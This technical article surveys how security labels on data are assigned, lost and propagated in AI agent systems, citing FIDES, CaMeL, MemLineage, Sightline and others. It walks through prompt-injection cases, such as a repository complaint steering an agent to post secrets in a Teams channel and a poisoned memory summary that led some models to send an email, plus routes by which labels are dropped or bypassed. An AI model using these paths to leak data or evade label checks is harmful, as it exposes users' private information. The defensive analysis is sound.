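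The second and third rules both apply to a tool with no labels on its results and no declared integrity, so the documentation doesn't make clear which one the framework uses. Microsoft's earlier *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (20 May 2026) describes a third behaviour, in which a tool the developer forgot to label counts as trusted and public. Microsoft also asked developers there whether an untrusted default would be better. It may have changed the default in response, since the documentation calls untrusted the "secure-by-default" choice.

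The developer guide and source code could answer this question, but Microsoft took the project repository offline in November 2026. Microsoft (2026) explained that two unauthorised versions of the Python package, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, contained code that steals credentials. A developer with a legitimate version can test the behaviour by giving an agent one tool with no labels, calling the tool from a trusted and public context, and then checking the context label.

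All three rules label the private notes as public, so which rule applies matters for integrity but not for confidentiality. By the algebra above, a forgotten tool fails closed only for integrity under the untrusted and public default, although Microsoft's documentation says that such a tool "fails closed rather than open".

The same gap weakens Microsoft's bug-report example, in which the framework blocks the comment because the file-reading tool labels the secrets as private. If that tool's developer forgot the label, the context would stay public, and the posting tool's confidentiality limit would allow the comment. The framework might still block the comment as untrusted, depending on how it treats tools with no declared integrity limit.

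Developers can change the default confidentiality for tool results to "private" or "user identity" in the settings. They need to consider context providers separately, because if an application adds retrieved documents as content items without a label, the first rule makes them trusted and public, the most permissive label available.

### When a label is wrong

A wrong label can do more damage than a missing one, because a policy that denies unlabelled calls will still accept a wrong label. GitHub's practice of labelling everything in a private repository as trusted can undermine confidentiality as well as integrity, because a policy can use the integrity label to determine whether to check confidentiality.

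The sample policy for Teams messages from Microsoft does this. With S as the set of channel members, a slightly simplified version is:

if I(context) = 1, allow

otherwise, if S ⊆ R(y), allow

otherwise, ask the user

The first line skips the comparison of readers. Microsoft argues that a user may legitimately want to share restricted information with new people, and that in a trusted context no outsider's text could have caused the request. The company calls this robust declassification, meaning that an attacker cannot cause a confidentiality label to be relaxed.

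Suppose a customer complaint in a private repository contains an instruction to post the company's unreleased plans in a Teams channel with outside contractors. With a correct label, the context is untrusted, and the contractors aren't permitted readers, so the engine prompts the user. GitHub's label makes the context trusted, so the engine allows the message without checking who is in the channel, even if the repository's confidentiality label is accurate.

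This failure can occur only in a client that applies both GitHub's labels and Microsoft's Teams policy. Copilot CLI's experimental mode doesn't do this, because it does not yet support servers other than GitHub's. But a shared label format is meant to let labels from one server govern calls to another, and the team that writes the messaging policy may not know how another team decides what is trusted.

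GitHub could fix this by basing integrity on who wrote each issue or comment instead of where it is stored. Alternatively, the company could remove the first line of the policy, so that a wrong integrity label no longer affects the comparison of readers. But the agent would then ask Alex for approval even when Alex had deliberately requested a message to the contractors.

The second line of the policy can also give the wrong result if the engine gets an incorrect list of channel members. The empty set is a subset of every set, so if a lookup returned no members, the check would pass as if every member were allowed to read the message. Whether a failed lookup has this effect depends on how the software reports the error, so this is worth testing.

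In Microsoft's label format, a label on a whole message applies by default to any part without its own label. In Microsoft's sample Teams call, the message is public, but a separate label limits its text to two readers. If the client left out that separate label, the text would be labelled public too.

### Better labels at the source

MCP currently offers a few optional annotations and advises clients to treat tools as untrusted, so a client cannot rely on getting the labels its policies need. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose making labels a required part of the protocol. Each server would have to provide at least a tool's capabilities (such as read-only), the confidentiality of its data and the trustworthiness of its output.

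The proposed labels can also express uncertainty. A server could mark a calendar entry's title as "yes", "no" or "unsure" under a tag for personal information, and "unsure" could prompt the agent to ask the user. With the usual defaults, an item that nobody has classified looks the same as one that somebody has judged public.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of a calendar agent, written in Alloy, a language for checking whether a design can reach a forbidden state. In their example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease and agrees to move a conflicting meeting. The agent then emails a colleague and gives the appointment as the reason for the change. Without policies, Alloy quickly found sequences of steps that leaked private data. With policies and confirmation steps, it found no such sequence within the length it searched, and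 the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people.

This is evidence that the rules work if the labels are right. The model assigns labels to its data, so it doesn't test whether real servers would label theirs correctly. A developer who has to fill in a confidentiality field may enter "public" everywhere. The researchers expect that companies can trust the labels on their own tools, but that an open market would need trusted vendors or some form of certification. They suggest that some labels may eventually be checkable against a tool's code.

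Software can also infer labels, though there is less evidence for this. The rules that Microsoft bases on MCP servers' published hints would cover many unlabelled tools at once, but the hints describe the tool, not each item it returns. An internal customer database may have no contact with the outside world and still be full of text that customers wrote. The rule that treats results from tools with a login as private would needlessly restrict the context if such a tool returned public web pages.

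In the abstract of a talk, IBM Research describes a way to infer labels from an agent's source code and deployment configuration, and then check them by monitoring network traffic and files while the agent runs. The abstract claims better accuracy but gives no figures. Code analysis could plausibly reveal that a forgotten tool reads a mailbox or contacts another server. It is less likely to reveal that Marco isn't allowed to see a particular email, because that depends on the email, not the code.

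Access-control lists are a better source for that information. An email's sender and recipients can provide its set of readers, as in the inbox example, and a shared document's permissions can provide the set for that document. In the calendar example, Doshi and colleagues treat event details as confidential to the attendees, so the attendee list provides the label. Nobody has to judge how sensitive the content is, and the lists already exist for other purposes.

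However, a label derived from permissions is wrong if the permissions are wrong. If Priya mistakenly stores the sales figures in a folder that the whole company can open, Marco becomes a permitted reader and the agent may send him the figures. An access list also doesn't provide an integrity label, since permission to read a document has little to do with who wrote its contents. Deriving integrity from access is roughly the mistake in GitHub's labelling.

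Companies may already label their files by sensitivity, and an agent could use those labels. Microsoft's *Manage Sensitivity Labels for Agent Embedded File Content* rates the effort of extending them to agents as medium. An organisation has to adapt its categories, decide how embedded content inherits labels, and check that the labels persist when an agent processes a document. Microsoft also warns that users may see restrictions on content that previously had no label.

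### The cost of restrictive defaults

A restrictive default is the only one of these remedies that covers sources nobody thought of. But it can block a lot of legitimate work, since one unlabelled item restricts everything the agent writes afterwards. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis* (2024) argues that giving an output the most restrictive label among its inputs is already too conservative for applications that combine text from varied sources. A restrictive default adds to the problem by treating harmless unlabelled items as restricted.

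A default label that seems reasonable for one item can make a long task impractical. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of items arrive unlabelled, independently of each other, and that the agent reads 20 items in a run. The chance that every item has a label is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In the other 64% of runs, a user-only default would make the agent ask before sending anything to anyone else. A public default would let the agent carry on in those runs, but the confidentiality label would not reflect at least one item it had read.

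It also matters how restrictive the default label is. In Agent Framework, "private" is more restrictive than "public" but less restrictive than "user identity". A default of "private" would keep unlabelled data out of public comments, but it would let an unlabelled password reach a tool that accepts private contexts. A default of "user identity" would prevent this but block far more tools.

Agent Framework has a dry-run mode that could help developers find missing labels before they commit to a strict default. It tracks labels without blocking anything, and according to Microsoft the audit log shows what would have been blocked. With the usual public default, a private source without a label would cause no confidentiality violations, so it would look harmless in the log. If developers set the default to "user identity" for the trial, unlabelled tool results would show up as violations when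 the agent later called a tool with a lower confidentiality limit. Developers could then label those sources, though the trial would reveal only the ones the agent read.

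## How are labels lost when data is stored, copied or handed on?

A label that was correct when data arrived can disappear later. Agents save text to files and databases, shorten long conversations and pass work to other agents. Each time, software copies the text, and unless it also copies the label, the next reader gets unlabelled text.

### The inbox example with a notes file

Suppose that on Monday Alex asks the agent to summarise Priya's email containing the sales figures and save the summary to a notes file. The host correctly labels the email with the readers {Alex, Priya}, and the summary inherits that label. The policy engine allows the write because only Alex can open the file. The file tool saves the text of the summary but not its label.

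On Thursday, Alex starts a new session and asks the agent to answer Marco. The new session hasn't read anything yet, so its context starts with the readers U, meaning everyone. The agent reads the notes file, which the file tool labels as public, and then Marco's email:

U ∩ U ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}

The engine allows the reply, and Marco may get the figures. If the summary had kept its label, the engine would have blocked the reply, because Alex would have been the only permitted reader, as in the original example.

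A user-only default label would have prevented the leak only if the file tool had left the label empty. The default never applies if the tool's developer has declared all its output public.

The host could have caught the problem on Monday by considering how a later session would label the file. Write R(F) and I(F) for the readers and integrity that a later session will assign to whatever it reads from a store F. Saving an item y in F is safe only if

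R(F) ⊆ R(y) and I(F) ≤ I(y)

Here R(F) = U, which is not a subset of {Alex, Priya}, so the host should either save the label with the summary or refuse the write. A store that can't keep labels has to count as a sink, even if it's a private file on Alex's computer.

### Where the label can come off

The same thing can happen wherever software stores text or passes it on:

| Where the text goes | What has to go with it | Who has to store it | What the next reader gets otherwise |
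|---|---|---|---|
| File | A label for this version of the contents | File tool or operating system | Text with the file tool's usual label |
| Database row | A label for the row | Application that writes the row | Data with one label for the whole table, or none |
| Vector index | The document's label, on every passage | Indexing job | Passages from private and public documents that look alike |
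| Memory entry | The combined label and a list of sources | Memory service | A note that appears to be the agent's own |
| Compacted conversation | The combined label of every message that the summary replaces | Host | A summary of private messages in a public context |
| Cache | The result's label and the user who requested it | Cache | Possibly another user's private result |
| Restarted session | The context label | Host | Old messages in a new, public context |
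| Sub-agent | A label on the task and another on the answer | Host of each agent | Text that appears to come from a trusted colleague |
| MCP client | The label in the result's metadata | Client | The result without its label |

A vector index stores passages from documents in a numerical form that lets an agent search by meaning. The indexing job may run weeks before the agent does, under an account that can open every document. If the job copies the text without its labels, a search may return a passage from Priya's email next to one from the cafeteria menu, and the host can't tell which is private. When a database query returns a total calculated from thousands of rows, the query tool has to combine the labels of all those rows, including the ones it doesn't display.

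When a conversation gets too long for the model, the host compacts it by replacing older messages with a summary. If the host then recalculates the context label from the messages that remain, the new label leaves out the label on Priya's email, even though the summary may contain her figures. The summary needs the combined label of everything it replaced, so compaction doesn't reduce label creep.

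A cache can do more harm than an ordinary store. Suppose it looks up results only by the wording of the query. If Alex's agent requests the quarterly figures and Marco's agent later sends the same query, the cache could return Alex's copy without checking with the sales system that Marco may see it. To prevent this, the cache has to keep each user's results separate or check that the stored label allows the new reader.

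To keep the context label when a session restarts, the host has to save it with the conversation. Microsoft's ACS is stateless, so it does not save the label.

If an MCP client ignores label metadata and passes a result from one server to another, the second server receives text with no label. Even a client that supports labels may keep them in its own records and omit them when it passes a result to a sub-agent.

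### Memory that rewrites itself

Memory services often merge old entries to save space. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that provenance, the record of where information came from, is usually lost first. The survey explains that a single summary without sources replaces many entries that had them, and the agent may then attribute facts to the wrong source. Missing labels also weaken confidentiality. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), a system without mandatory labels can't distinguish one user's preferences from a group's sensitive playbooks, so leaks between sessions become the default.

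Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, tested a case much like Alex's notes file, but for integrity. In the first session, an agent summarised an outside vendor's document and saved the summary to memory. In the second, it retrieved only the summary and tried to send an email based on it. With no defence, the summary counted as trusted and the email was sent. Signing each memory entry made no difference, because the signature correctly showed who had saved the summary but contained no information about the source document.

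MemLineage also stores a list of parents, the earlier entries that were in the agent's context when it wrote the new one. The signature covers each record's writer, trust level, list of parents, and fingerprints of the original data and the context. In the test, the summary kept its link to the vendor's document, and the system blocked the email.

The researchers scripted the agent's behaviour in that test, but they also ran the workflow with live models. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex sent the email in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10, while GPT-5.2 never attempted to send it. With MemLineage, no email went out. The samples are small, but they suggest that losing the label matters in practice, at least with some models.

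MemLineage wouldn't have protected Priya's figures, because it tracks only trust and leaves confidentiality to other defences. It can also lose trust labels when it estimates how strongly each parent influenced a new entry, because only parents above a threshold pass on their label. If no parent reaches the threshold, the entry counts as trusted. In one scenario, each summary is based on the previous one, and the estimated influence at step k is 0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹. By the fifth summary it has fallen to about 0.22, so with a threshold of 0.3 the system would trust that summary even though the chain began with a stranger's document. The main tests avoided this by counting every retrieved entry as a full parent, which is safer but restricts more of the agent's memory.

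Other designs attach labels to individual entries. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes a gateway in front of all memory, with each agent's entries private unless someone explicitly shares them. An example record in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) would link an entry to the user's original request, the tool call that produced it and the permission under which the agent saved it. The record could also bar the entry from other sessions.

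If Alex's notes file has one label and contains summaries of both Priya's and Marco's emails, only Alex may read anything the agent derives from it, so the agent couldn't use its note about Marco's question to answer Marco. Labelling each note separately would avoid this problem, as long as the memory service returned only the note about Marco's question.

### Passing work to another agent

Suppose Alex's agent has read Priya's email and asks a sub-agent to draft the reply to Marco. The sub-agent has its own context label, which starts as public unless the host copies the email's restriction to it. Labels must also be passed back with the sub-agent's answer. If the sub-agent consulted a stranger's web page, its answer is untrusted, and so is the main agent's context after the main agent reads that answer.

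*Facts Without Rules* (2026) examines what happens when an agent passes on a fact but drops the rule about who may see it. If the next agent discloses the fact, the cause is the missing rule rather than poor judgement. Counting leaks alone underestimates how often rules are lost. In a study with three handoffs, later agents sometimes dropped the protected fact along with its rule, so leaks could fall even as more rules were lost. The paper also finds that making a restriction prominent in the prompt is not a reliable control. It recommends dedicated fields for the audience and source, with software that stops when it can't fill them in confidently.

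Some systems don't rely on agents to preserve labels. *SafeFlow* (2026) copies labels along with every message and retrieval between agents, and a model's explanation can't remove them. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) keeps the records in the enforcement software instead of the agents' memory, because agents' accounts may be incomplete or inconsistent. It can track a value reliably only if the value passes through a tool wrapper or some other point that the software observes.

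*Agentic AI Defense* (2026) reports a test in which one agent read an untrusted instruction and passed it to a second agent with a separate context. The message went through the labelling layer, so the label reached the second agent and the layer blocked that agent's critical tool call. This protection isn't guaranteed if an agent paraphrases the instruction and sends it by a route outside the layer.

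### How often do labels get lost?

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) gives a figure close to a loss rate. Its benchmark has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, and half of the scenarios contain a real flow from a source to a sink. In 30 of those 200, the flow crosses from one session or agent to another. For example, an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast on the first day and puts it in a report on the fourth.

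A baseline based on FIDES detected 5 of the 30 flows between sessions or agents, but 29 of 30 flows in which the source's wording reached the sink largely intact. The researchers' own tool, NeuroTaint, detected 28 of the 30 flows between sessions or agents. It saves the labels in a metadata field next to each stored value and reloads them when the agent retrieves the value.

The 83% is a rate of missed detections, and it doesn't show how often products lose labels in normal use. The same researchers also designed the benchmark and one of the two competitors. The baseline flagged nothing on four of the frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 misses on the benchmark, so some of the 25 misses may have had other causes. NeuroTaint examines logs after a run has finished, so it can find a leak but can't stop one.

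Still, the gap is large and is consistent with FIDES's design. According to Ouyang and Hou, FIDES doesn't keep labels when an agent writes a derived entry to memory. FIDES stopped every attack on the AgentDojo benchmark, but Ouyang and Hou found no memory in AgentDojo that lasts across sessions, so that result doesn't test for this failure.

### Labels that are out of date

A stored label can also become wrong without being lost, because permissions, channel membership and file contents can change after the host records it.

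Suppose Marco can open the folder with Priya's figures on Monday, so the agent labels its summary {Alex, Priya, Marco}. Priya removes Marco from the folder on Tuesday, but the stored label still lists him on Thursday, so the engine lets the agent send him the summary. Labels can also become too strict. If the company publishes the figures on Friday, the old label will keep blocking messages that are now harmless.

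Channel membership can go out of date in both the label and the host's list of a message's recipients. A label may list the people who belonged to the finance channel on Monday. If Nina joins on Tuesday, the engine will block a message to the channel because she isn't on the label's list. If Omar leaves, the label still permits him to read the data. Storing the channel's name in the label and looking up its members at each check would fix both errors, provided that new members may read old messages. The host's list of recipients must also be current. If it is a day old and omits Nina, the engine may allow a message that she isn't supposed to see.

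A file's contents can change while its permissions stay the same. If the host labels a notes file as public and Alex later pastes in some salaries, a label tied to the file's name will still be "public". A label tied to a fingerprint of the contents would no longer match, so the host could treat the file as unlabelled.

To deal with revoked permissions, the host can check the sources again before it sends anything. If the agent derived y from n sources and P₁ to Pₙ are the sets of people who may read those sources now, then a safe set of readers is

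R(y) ∩ P₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

This check can remove readers but never add any, because the stored set R(y) remains in the formula. Relaxing the label after the figures become public still takes a deliberate decision.

The check requires the host to store a list of sources, since a combined label such as {Alex} doesn't identify the emails it came from. It also takes time, as a summary of 50 emails could need 50 lookups. If somebody has deleted one of the emails, the host has to block the message or ask Alex.

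According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), current defences typically check memory entries when an agent writes them and don't reassess them later. The paper recommends version histories, expiry dates and a way to undo changes. Expiry dates take the least work, because they need no lookups to limit how long a wrong label can last. Formats that reveal tampering are less useful here, because the stored summary doesn't change when Priya removes Marco.

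### Labels in the operating system

Operating-system researchers worked on keeping labels on stored data long before AI agents. *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions* (Krohn, Yip and colleagues, 2007) describes Flume, which adds labels to processes and files on Linux and OpenBSD. If the tag b marks Bob's private data, a process that has read the data has b in its label. It can write only to files and processes that also have b, it can't use the network, and it can't remove b without a special privilege.

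Under these rules, Alex's agent could have saved Priya's figures only to a file with the right tag. Any process that read the file on Thursday would have needed the same tag, and a process with that tag could not have emailed Marco without the help of a privileged program. The label would have survived because the system enforcing the rules, rather than the agent's file tool, would have maintained it.

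The Flume researchers adapted a wiki with 91,000 lines of code to use Flume by changing about a thousand lines and adding a security module of similar size. The adapted wiki was 43% slower for reading and 34% slower for writing, mainly because Flume runs outside the kernel. Flume's tracking is also coarse, because each process has a single secrecy label. If the agent runs as one process, everything it holds in memory shares that label.

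Two earlier systems, Asbestos and HiStar, built labels into new operating systems. Asbestos labels messages between processes, while HiStar labels threads and segments of data. Krohn and colleagues note that both rely on much less trusted code than Flume, but don't automatically get the hardware support and other improvements that mainstream systems receive. HiStar requires threads to request label changes explicitly, because an automatic change can itself leak information. An agent's context label changes automatically with every read, so it can leak information in the same way.

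TaintDroid (2010) tracked private data on smartphones. It could follow individual values within a running program, but it gave each stored file only one label. If an app writes one private phone number to a long log file, the whole file is labelled private, and so is anything the app later reads from it.

*AgentLoupe* (2026) applies file labels to monitoring agents. When a labelled process writes a file, AgentLoupe stores the label with the operating system's record of that file and passes it to the next process that opens the file. These labels trace actions back to the prompt that caused them. AgentLoupe blocks labels from other sessions to keep them from spreading everywhere. This restriction is sensible for tracing causes, but a confidentiality label with the same restriction would disappear between Alex's Monday and Thursday sessions.

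### Agent libOS

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that tracks labels across an agent's memory, messages and files. It stores memory as versioned objects. Each piece of data has a combined label and permanent references to the exact versions of the objects and files it came from. File bindings provide the references for files, though Zhang explains them in less detail than objects.

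In the inbox example, Monday's summary would become an object with a restrictive label and a reference to the version of Priya's email that the agent had read. An agent that used the object on Thursday would inherit the label and the reference. Just before the agent sent a message, the runtime would check the sources again instead of relying on an earlier check.

The references also limit what an approval covers. If Alex approves an exception, it applies once, to that exact message, recipient and set of source versions. If one of the sources then changes, the agent can't use the old approval. The approval never changes the label on the original data. Permissions can still go stale, however. If Priya removes Marco from a folder on another server, the runtime can account for the change only if the host fetches the new permissions.

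Messages between agents keep their labels, and the receiving agent must have permission to accept that kind of data. For each model call, the runtime records which objects it included and whether it included each one in full, shortened it or cut it off. That record would let an investigator trace a compacted conversation back to Priya's email.

The runtime saves objects' metadata permanently, including their labels, but normally keeps their contents only while it is running. After a restart, the label on Monday's summary may therefore survive without the summary, unless a checkpoint saved the contents too. When the runtime creates a new agent from a checkpoint, it leaves out any permissions revoked since the checkpoint.

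These are the trade-offs among the systems that keep labels on stored data or messages:

| System | What it labels | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | Messages between processes | Automatic improvements from mainstream systems |
| HiStar | Threads and segments of data | Automatic improvements from mainstream systems |
| Flume | Processes and files | 34% to 43% of speed in the wiki test, and separate labels within a process |
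| TaintDroid | Values in running programs, and whole files | Separate labels within a file |
| Agent libOS | Versioned objects, file bindings and messages | Precision, because it keeps labels even when the model seems to have ignored the data |

Zhang tested Agent libOS on 33 scripted tasks but didn't measure how much it slows an agent down. The full system allowed none of the unauthorised effects that the tests looked for, while a version without the separation between agents' memories allowed two. The tasks covered permissions, tools and recovery as well as data flow, so they don't separately measure how reliably labels survive storage. The runtime can't observe programs that bypass it. If Alex copies the notes file with an ordinary file manager, the copy has no binding, and the next agent to read it has to start again with a default label.

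## Can labels follow data through the language model?

Even if the host labels every source and keeps every label, it still has to decide how to label what the model writes. An analyst can read a database query's code to see which inputs reach its output, but nobody can tell from a language model's weights whether a reply to Marco drew on Priya's email.

### Why the whole context counts

A language model produces one token at a time. For each new token, its attention mechanism assigns weights to the earlier tokens and uses those weights to combine information from them. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes attention as the only operation in a transformer, the usual design of language model, that moves information from one position in the text to another.

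Xu and colleagues prove that it is unsafe in general for a host to drop a text's label because the model's attention weights on that text are close to zero. In an example they constructed, one part of a model gives a word about two billionths of its attention, yet changing that word changes the output, because a different word in the same place would have received nearly all the attention. A high weight doesn't prove that the model used the text either, since a model can attend closely to a delimiter between two documents without using it.

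The safe rule is therefore still to give each output the context label, which assumes that every input contributed to it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label propagation through language models an open problem and accepts this assumption for now.

This assumption is often correct for a single call to a model. Xu and colleagues examined calls from 2,103 families of open-source repositories and found that 12% to 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. But a developer had chosen each of those inputs for a particular prompt, whereas an agent's conversation accumulates everything the agent has read, so a larger share of it is probably irrelevant.

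### How labels creep

*APPA* points out that a context label must eventually stop changing if the number of possible labels is finite, because it can only become more restrictive. In a company of n people with two levels of trust, it can change at most n + 1 times. It usually stops changing much sooner. In the inbox example, two emails left Alex as the only reader.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates label creep to find out how much a better arrangement of agents could help. In most of its experiments, several agents share a task of 20 tool calls, some of which bring in sensitive data. Once sensitive data reaches an agent, that agent's label rises permanently, even if the agent only passes the data on. The paper measures lost usefulness as the share of tool calls that bring in sensitive data or run under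 a sensitive label.

The baseline was an ideal arrangement, in which two agents have a direct connection whenever the task requires them to exchange data. With five agents and four sensitive calls, a star, in which every message passes through a central orchestrator, did about 5 percentage points worse than the ideal, and a ring did about 3 points worse. Adding agents reduced the loss, as did giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents. But more agents mean more connections to monitor. If every agent can talk to every other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190.

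Even the ideal arrangement lost usefulness, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need ways to declassify data. The simulation used random tasks and no language model, and it counted a call under a sensitive label as a loss even if a real policy would have allowed the call. The results are therefore more useful for comparing arrangements than for estimating how much work a real agent would lose.

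A user whose agent keeps getting blocked will look for ways to reset or narrow its label:

- Start a new session. This is safe if nothing from the old session comes along, including notes and summaries.
- Delete Priya's email from the conversation and recalculate the label. This is unsafe if the model's later messages stay, because it wrote them after reading the email. The host would have to rewind the conversation to the point before the read.
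- Approve each blocked message, which soon becomes a habit.
- Relabel the source as public. This ends the prompts, and with them the protection of everything else from that source.

### A lunch invitation that reveals a secret

Even if the agent doesn't copy Priya's figures into a message, it can reveal something about them through a decision. Suppose Alex asks the agent to invite Marco to lunch only if Priya's email shows that sales rose, and Marco knows about this instruction. The message "Lunch on Thursday?" contains no sales figures, but Marco learns one bit of information, because he can infer whether sales rose from whether the message arrives. Researchers call this an implicit flow, while copying the figures would be an explicit flow.

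A whole-context label prevents this leak. The agent has read Priya's email by the time it writes the invitation, so only Alex and Priya are permitted readers and the engine blocks the message. Marco receives no message, whether sales rose or fell.

Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy for their agent loop, but this property doesn't rule out leaks through implicit flows. They considered non-interference, a stronger property that also covers implicit flows, but judged it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid an agent to use any tool that may write somewhere public once it had used a tool that may read secrets.

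### Tracking data in a program

CaMeL gains precision by moving much of the work out of the model. The agent first writes code to solve the user's task, so ordinary analysis can be applied to the data flow and control flow of its plan (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*). An interpreter then runs the program and enforces the policy. It can label each variable separately, so a reply built only from Marco's email doesn't inherit the label on Priya's.

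However, labels on variables can miss the lunch invitation. The relevant part of the program might be:

if sales_rose: send(Marco, "Lunch on Thursday?")

The program's author wrote the message text as a constant, so anyone may read it and R(text) = U, where U is the set of all readers. An interpreter that checks only the message's data would allow the message.

To catch the leak, the interpreter has to track control dependencies too. *SPA* does this with a program-counter label, which records the labels of the conditions that led to the current step. Inside the branch, the calculation becomes

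R(step) = R(text) ∩ R(condition) = U ∩ {Alex, Priya} = {Alex, Priya}

and the message to Marco fails the check. *SPA* treats loops the same way. If a program sent Marco one harmless message for each of Alex's private emails, every message would inherit the label of the emails, so Marco couldn't learn how many there were. CaMeL has a stricter mode that also counts control dependencies. The price is some of the precision that the program provided, because every action in a branch inherits the label of its condition.

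The design assumes that the agent can write a useful program before it has seen the data, and that its tools have clear meanings. The effect of `send_email` is clear from the call, but a click at some position on a screen gives the interpreter little information about its effect. If the program calls a model to summarise a text, the interpreter can't track how data flows within that call, so *SPA* gives the result the combined label of the call's inputs and the current control context.

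### Hiding data from the main model

FIDES keeps the usual agent loop but hides restricted data from the main model, as Agent Framework does with untrusted results. It substitutes variable names for only those parts of a tool result that would make the context label more restrictive. The main model can pass these names to another tool, and the software fills in the contents just before the call. The second model, which has no tools, is called the quarantined model. Its answer goes into a new variable, whose label combines the context label with the labels of all the variables that model read.

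This could solve the inbox problem. If the software hides both emails, the quarantined model can draft a reply to Marco from his email alone. Alex's request is public, so the reply has the readers

U ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}

and the engine allows it. A separate call can draft the reply to Priya. With a whole-context label, the engine would have blocked both replies. The design permits this use of variables, but in their tests Costa and colleagues hid only untrusted data and left confidentiality to the policies.

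FIDES also labels the decision to call a tool separately from each argument in the call. A policy can therefore require that only trusted data influence the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient, but allow untrusted text in the message. An attacker can still affect that text. In one of the researchers' examples, an email could instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary.

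The method assumes that the main model can plan without seeing the hidden data. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the data contain. Forwarding the three latest emails is data independent, but creating a calendar event only if one of them asks for a meeting is not, because the next step depends on what the emails say. If the model opens the variable to read them, the context takes on the variable's label and label creep starts again. In AgentDojo, the researchers classified 5% of the office tasks as data dependent, but more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks.

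Hiding data can also lead an agent to make poorly informed decisions. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts and dates, but not the subject lines, which were untrusted. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without looking at the subject lines. The change didn't violate any policy, though a user would probably expect the agent to check what the payment was for.

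### Limiting the answer to a few values

FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a short list. It adds the answer's type to the answer's label, so a policy can treat a short answer more leniently than free text. In the calendar task, the main model would receive only a yes or no on whether an email contains a meeting request. A choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is too little for an attacker to write instructions.

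This argument is much stronger for integrity than for confidentiality. The answer to "Did sales rise?" is also one bit, and that bit is what Marco wants to know. A policy that treated all yes-or-no answers as harmless would let the lunch invitation through. Together, twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million values (2²⁰), enough to identify a sales figure below a billion dollars to the nearest thousand. A policy that relies on answers being short should therefore also limit how many a run can release.

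Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the version they tested because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it, so their results don't show how well it works in practice.

### Estimating which inputs mattered

Another approach estimates which inputs influenced the model's response and keeps only their labels. Siddiqui and colleagues proposed such a method in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis* (2024). According to Costa and colleagues, it identifies the messages that influenced a response and then regenerates the response from those messages alone.

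Generating the response again limits what leaks if the method wrongly discards Priya's email. The new response may be worse, but the model can't copy figures it no longer has. A smaller leak remains, because the choice of which messages to keep depended on all of them.

Changing only the label of a finished response is riskier. If the software wrongly finds that Priya's email had no influence, the reply may already contain her figures, and the new label would let Marco read them. Xu and colleagues show how two common tests for influence can produce this error.

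One test removes an input and checks whether the output changes. It fails if the same information appears in another input, such as when Priya's figures are in both her email and an attached memo. Removing either copy leaves the output unchanged, so both seem irrelevant. On duplicated content, this test scored between 54 and 69 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

The other test uses gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in the input would alter the probability p of an output token. If J describes how strongly the input affects the model's raw scores, then

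size of gradient ≤ √2 × (1 − p) × size of J

As p approaches 1, the gradient approaches zero, even if the input determined the answer. Values of p close to 1 are common. For about one in five outputs of the model Qwen3-8B, all the alternatives together had a probability below 1%. A decision such as whether to invite Marco could easily be one of these cases.

Xu and colleagues built a tool, also called Sightline, that uses attention weights to infer which inputs a model used. They trained a simple classifier on labelled examples, then set its threshold on further examples to limit the share of used inputs it misses. With a limit of 1%, it missed about 1% of used inputs and correctly ruled out 44% to 66% of unused ones. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got past the integrity policy.

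The 1% limit is an average that holds only if new calls resemble the ones used for calibration. An attacker can write text that doesn't resemble them. Small error rates also accumulate. If each real flow had an independent 1% chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one in 100 flows would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Sightline may help reduce approval prompts when an occasional miss is acceptable, but it doesn't offer the kind of guarantee that a whole-context label does.

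Each of these methods adds an assumption:

| Method | Assumption it adds | What happens if the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-context label | None about the model | Not applicable, but many harmless actions need approval |
| Program with labelled variables (CaMeL) | The agent can plan before it sees the data, and the interpreter tracks every relevant dependency | The task fails, or a decision leaks data |
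| Hidden variables and a quarantined model (FIDES) | The main model can plan without the hidden data | The model opens a variable and label creep resumes |
| Constrained outputs | A few bits can do little harm | A short answer reveals the secret |
| Response generated again from influential messages | The selected messages are enough, and the selection reveals little | The response gets worse, or the selection leaks data |
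| Finished response with fewer labels (Sightline) | New calls resemble the calibration examples | Private data gets a label that is too permissive |

### What NeuroTaint detects

NeuroTaint, the auditing tool from Cai and colleagues, checks each call to a sink against the sources that could have contributed:

1. It looks for a random marker that it added to the source's text earlier.
2. It looks for overlapping wording.
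3. It compares the meaning of the source with the meaning of the call's arguments, using the whole source and then short passages from it.
4. If it has found nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call had the source returned something neutral.

Marco's lunch invitation shares neither wording nor meaning with Priya's email, so only step 4 could connect them. That step relies on a model's judgement. It also normally replaces one source at a time, so, like the removal test, it may miss information that appears in more than one source.

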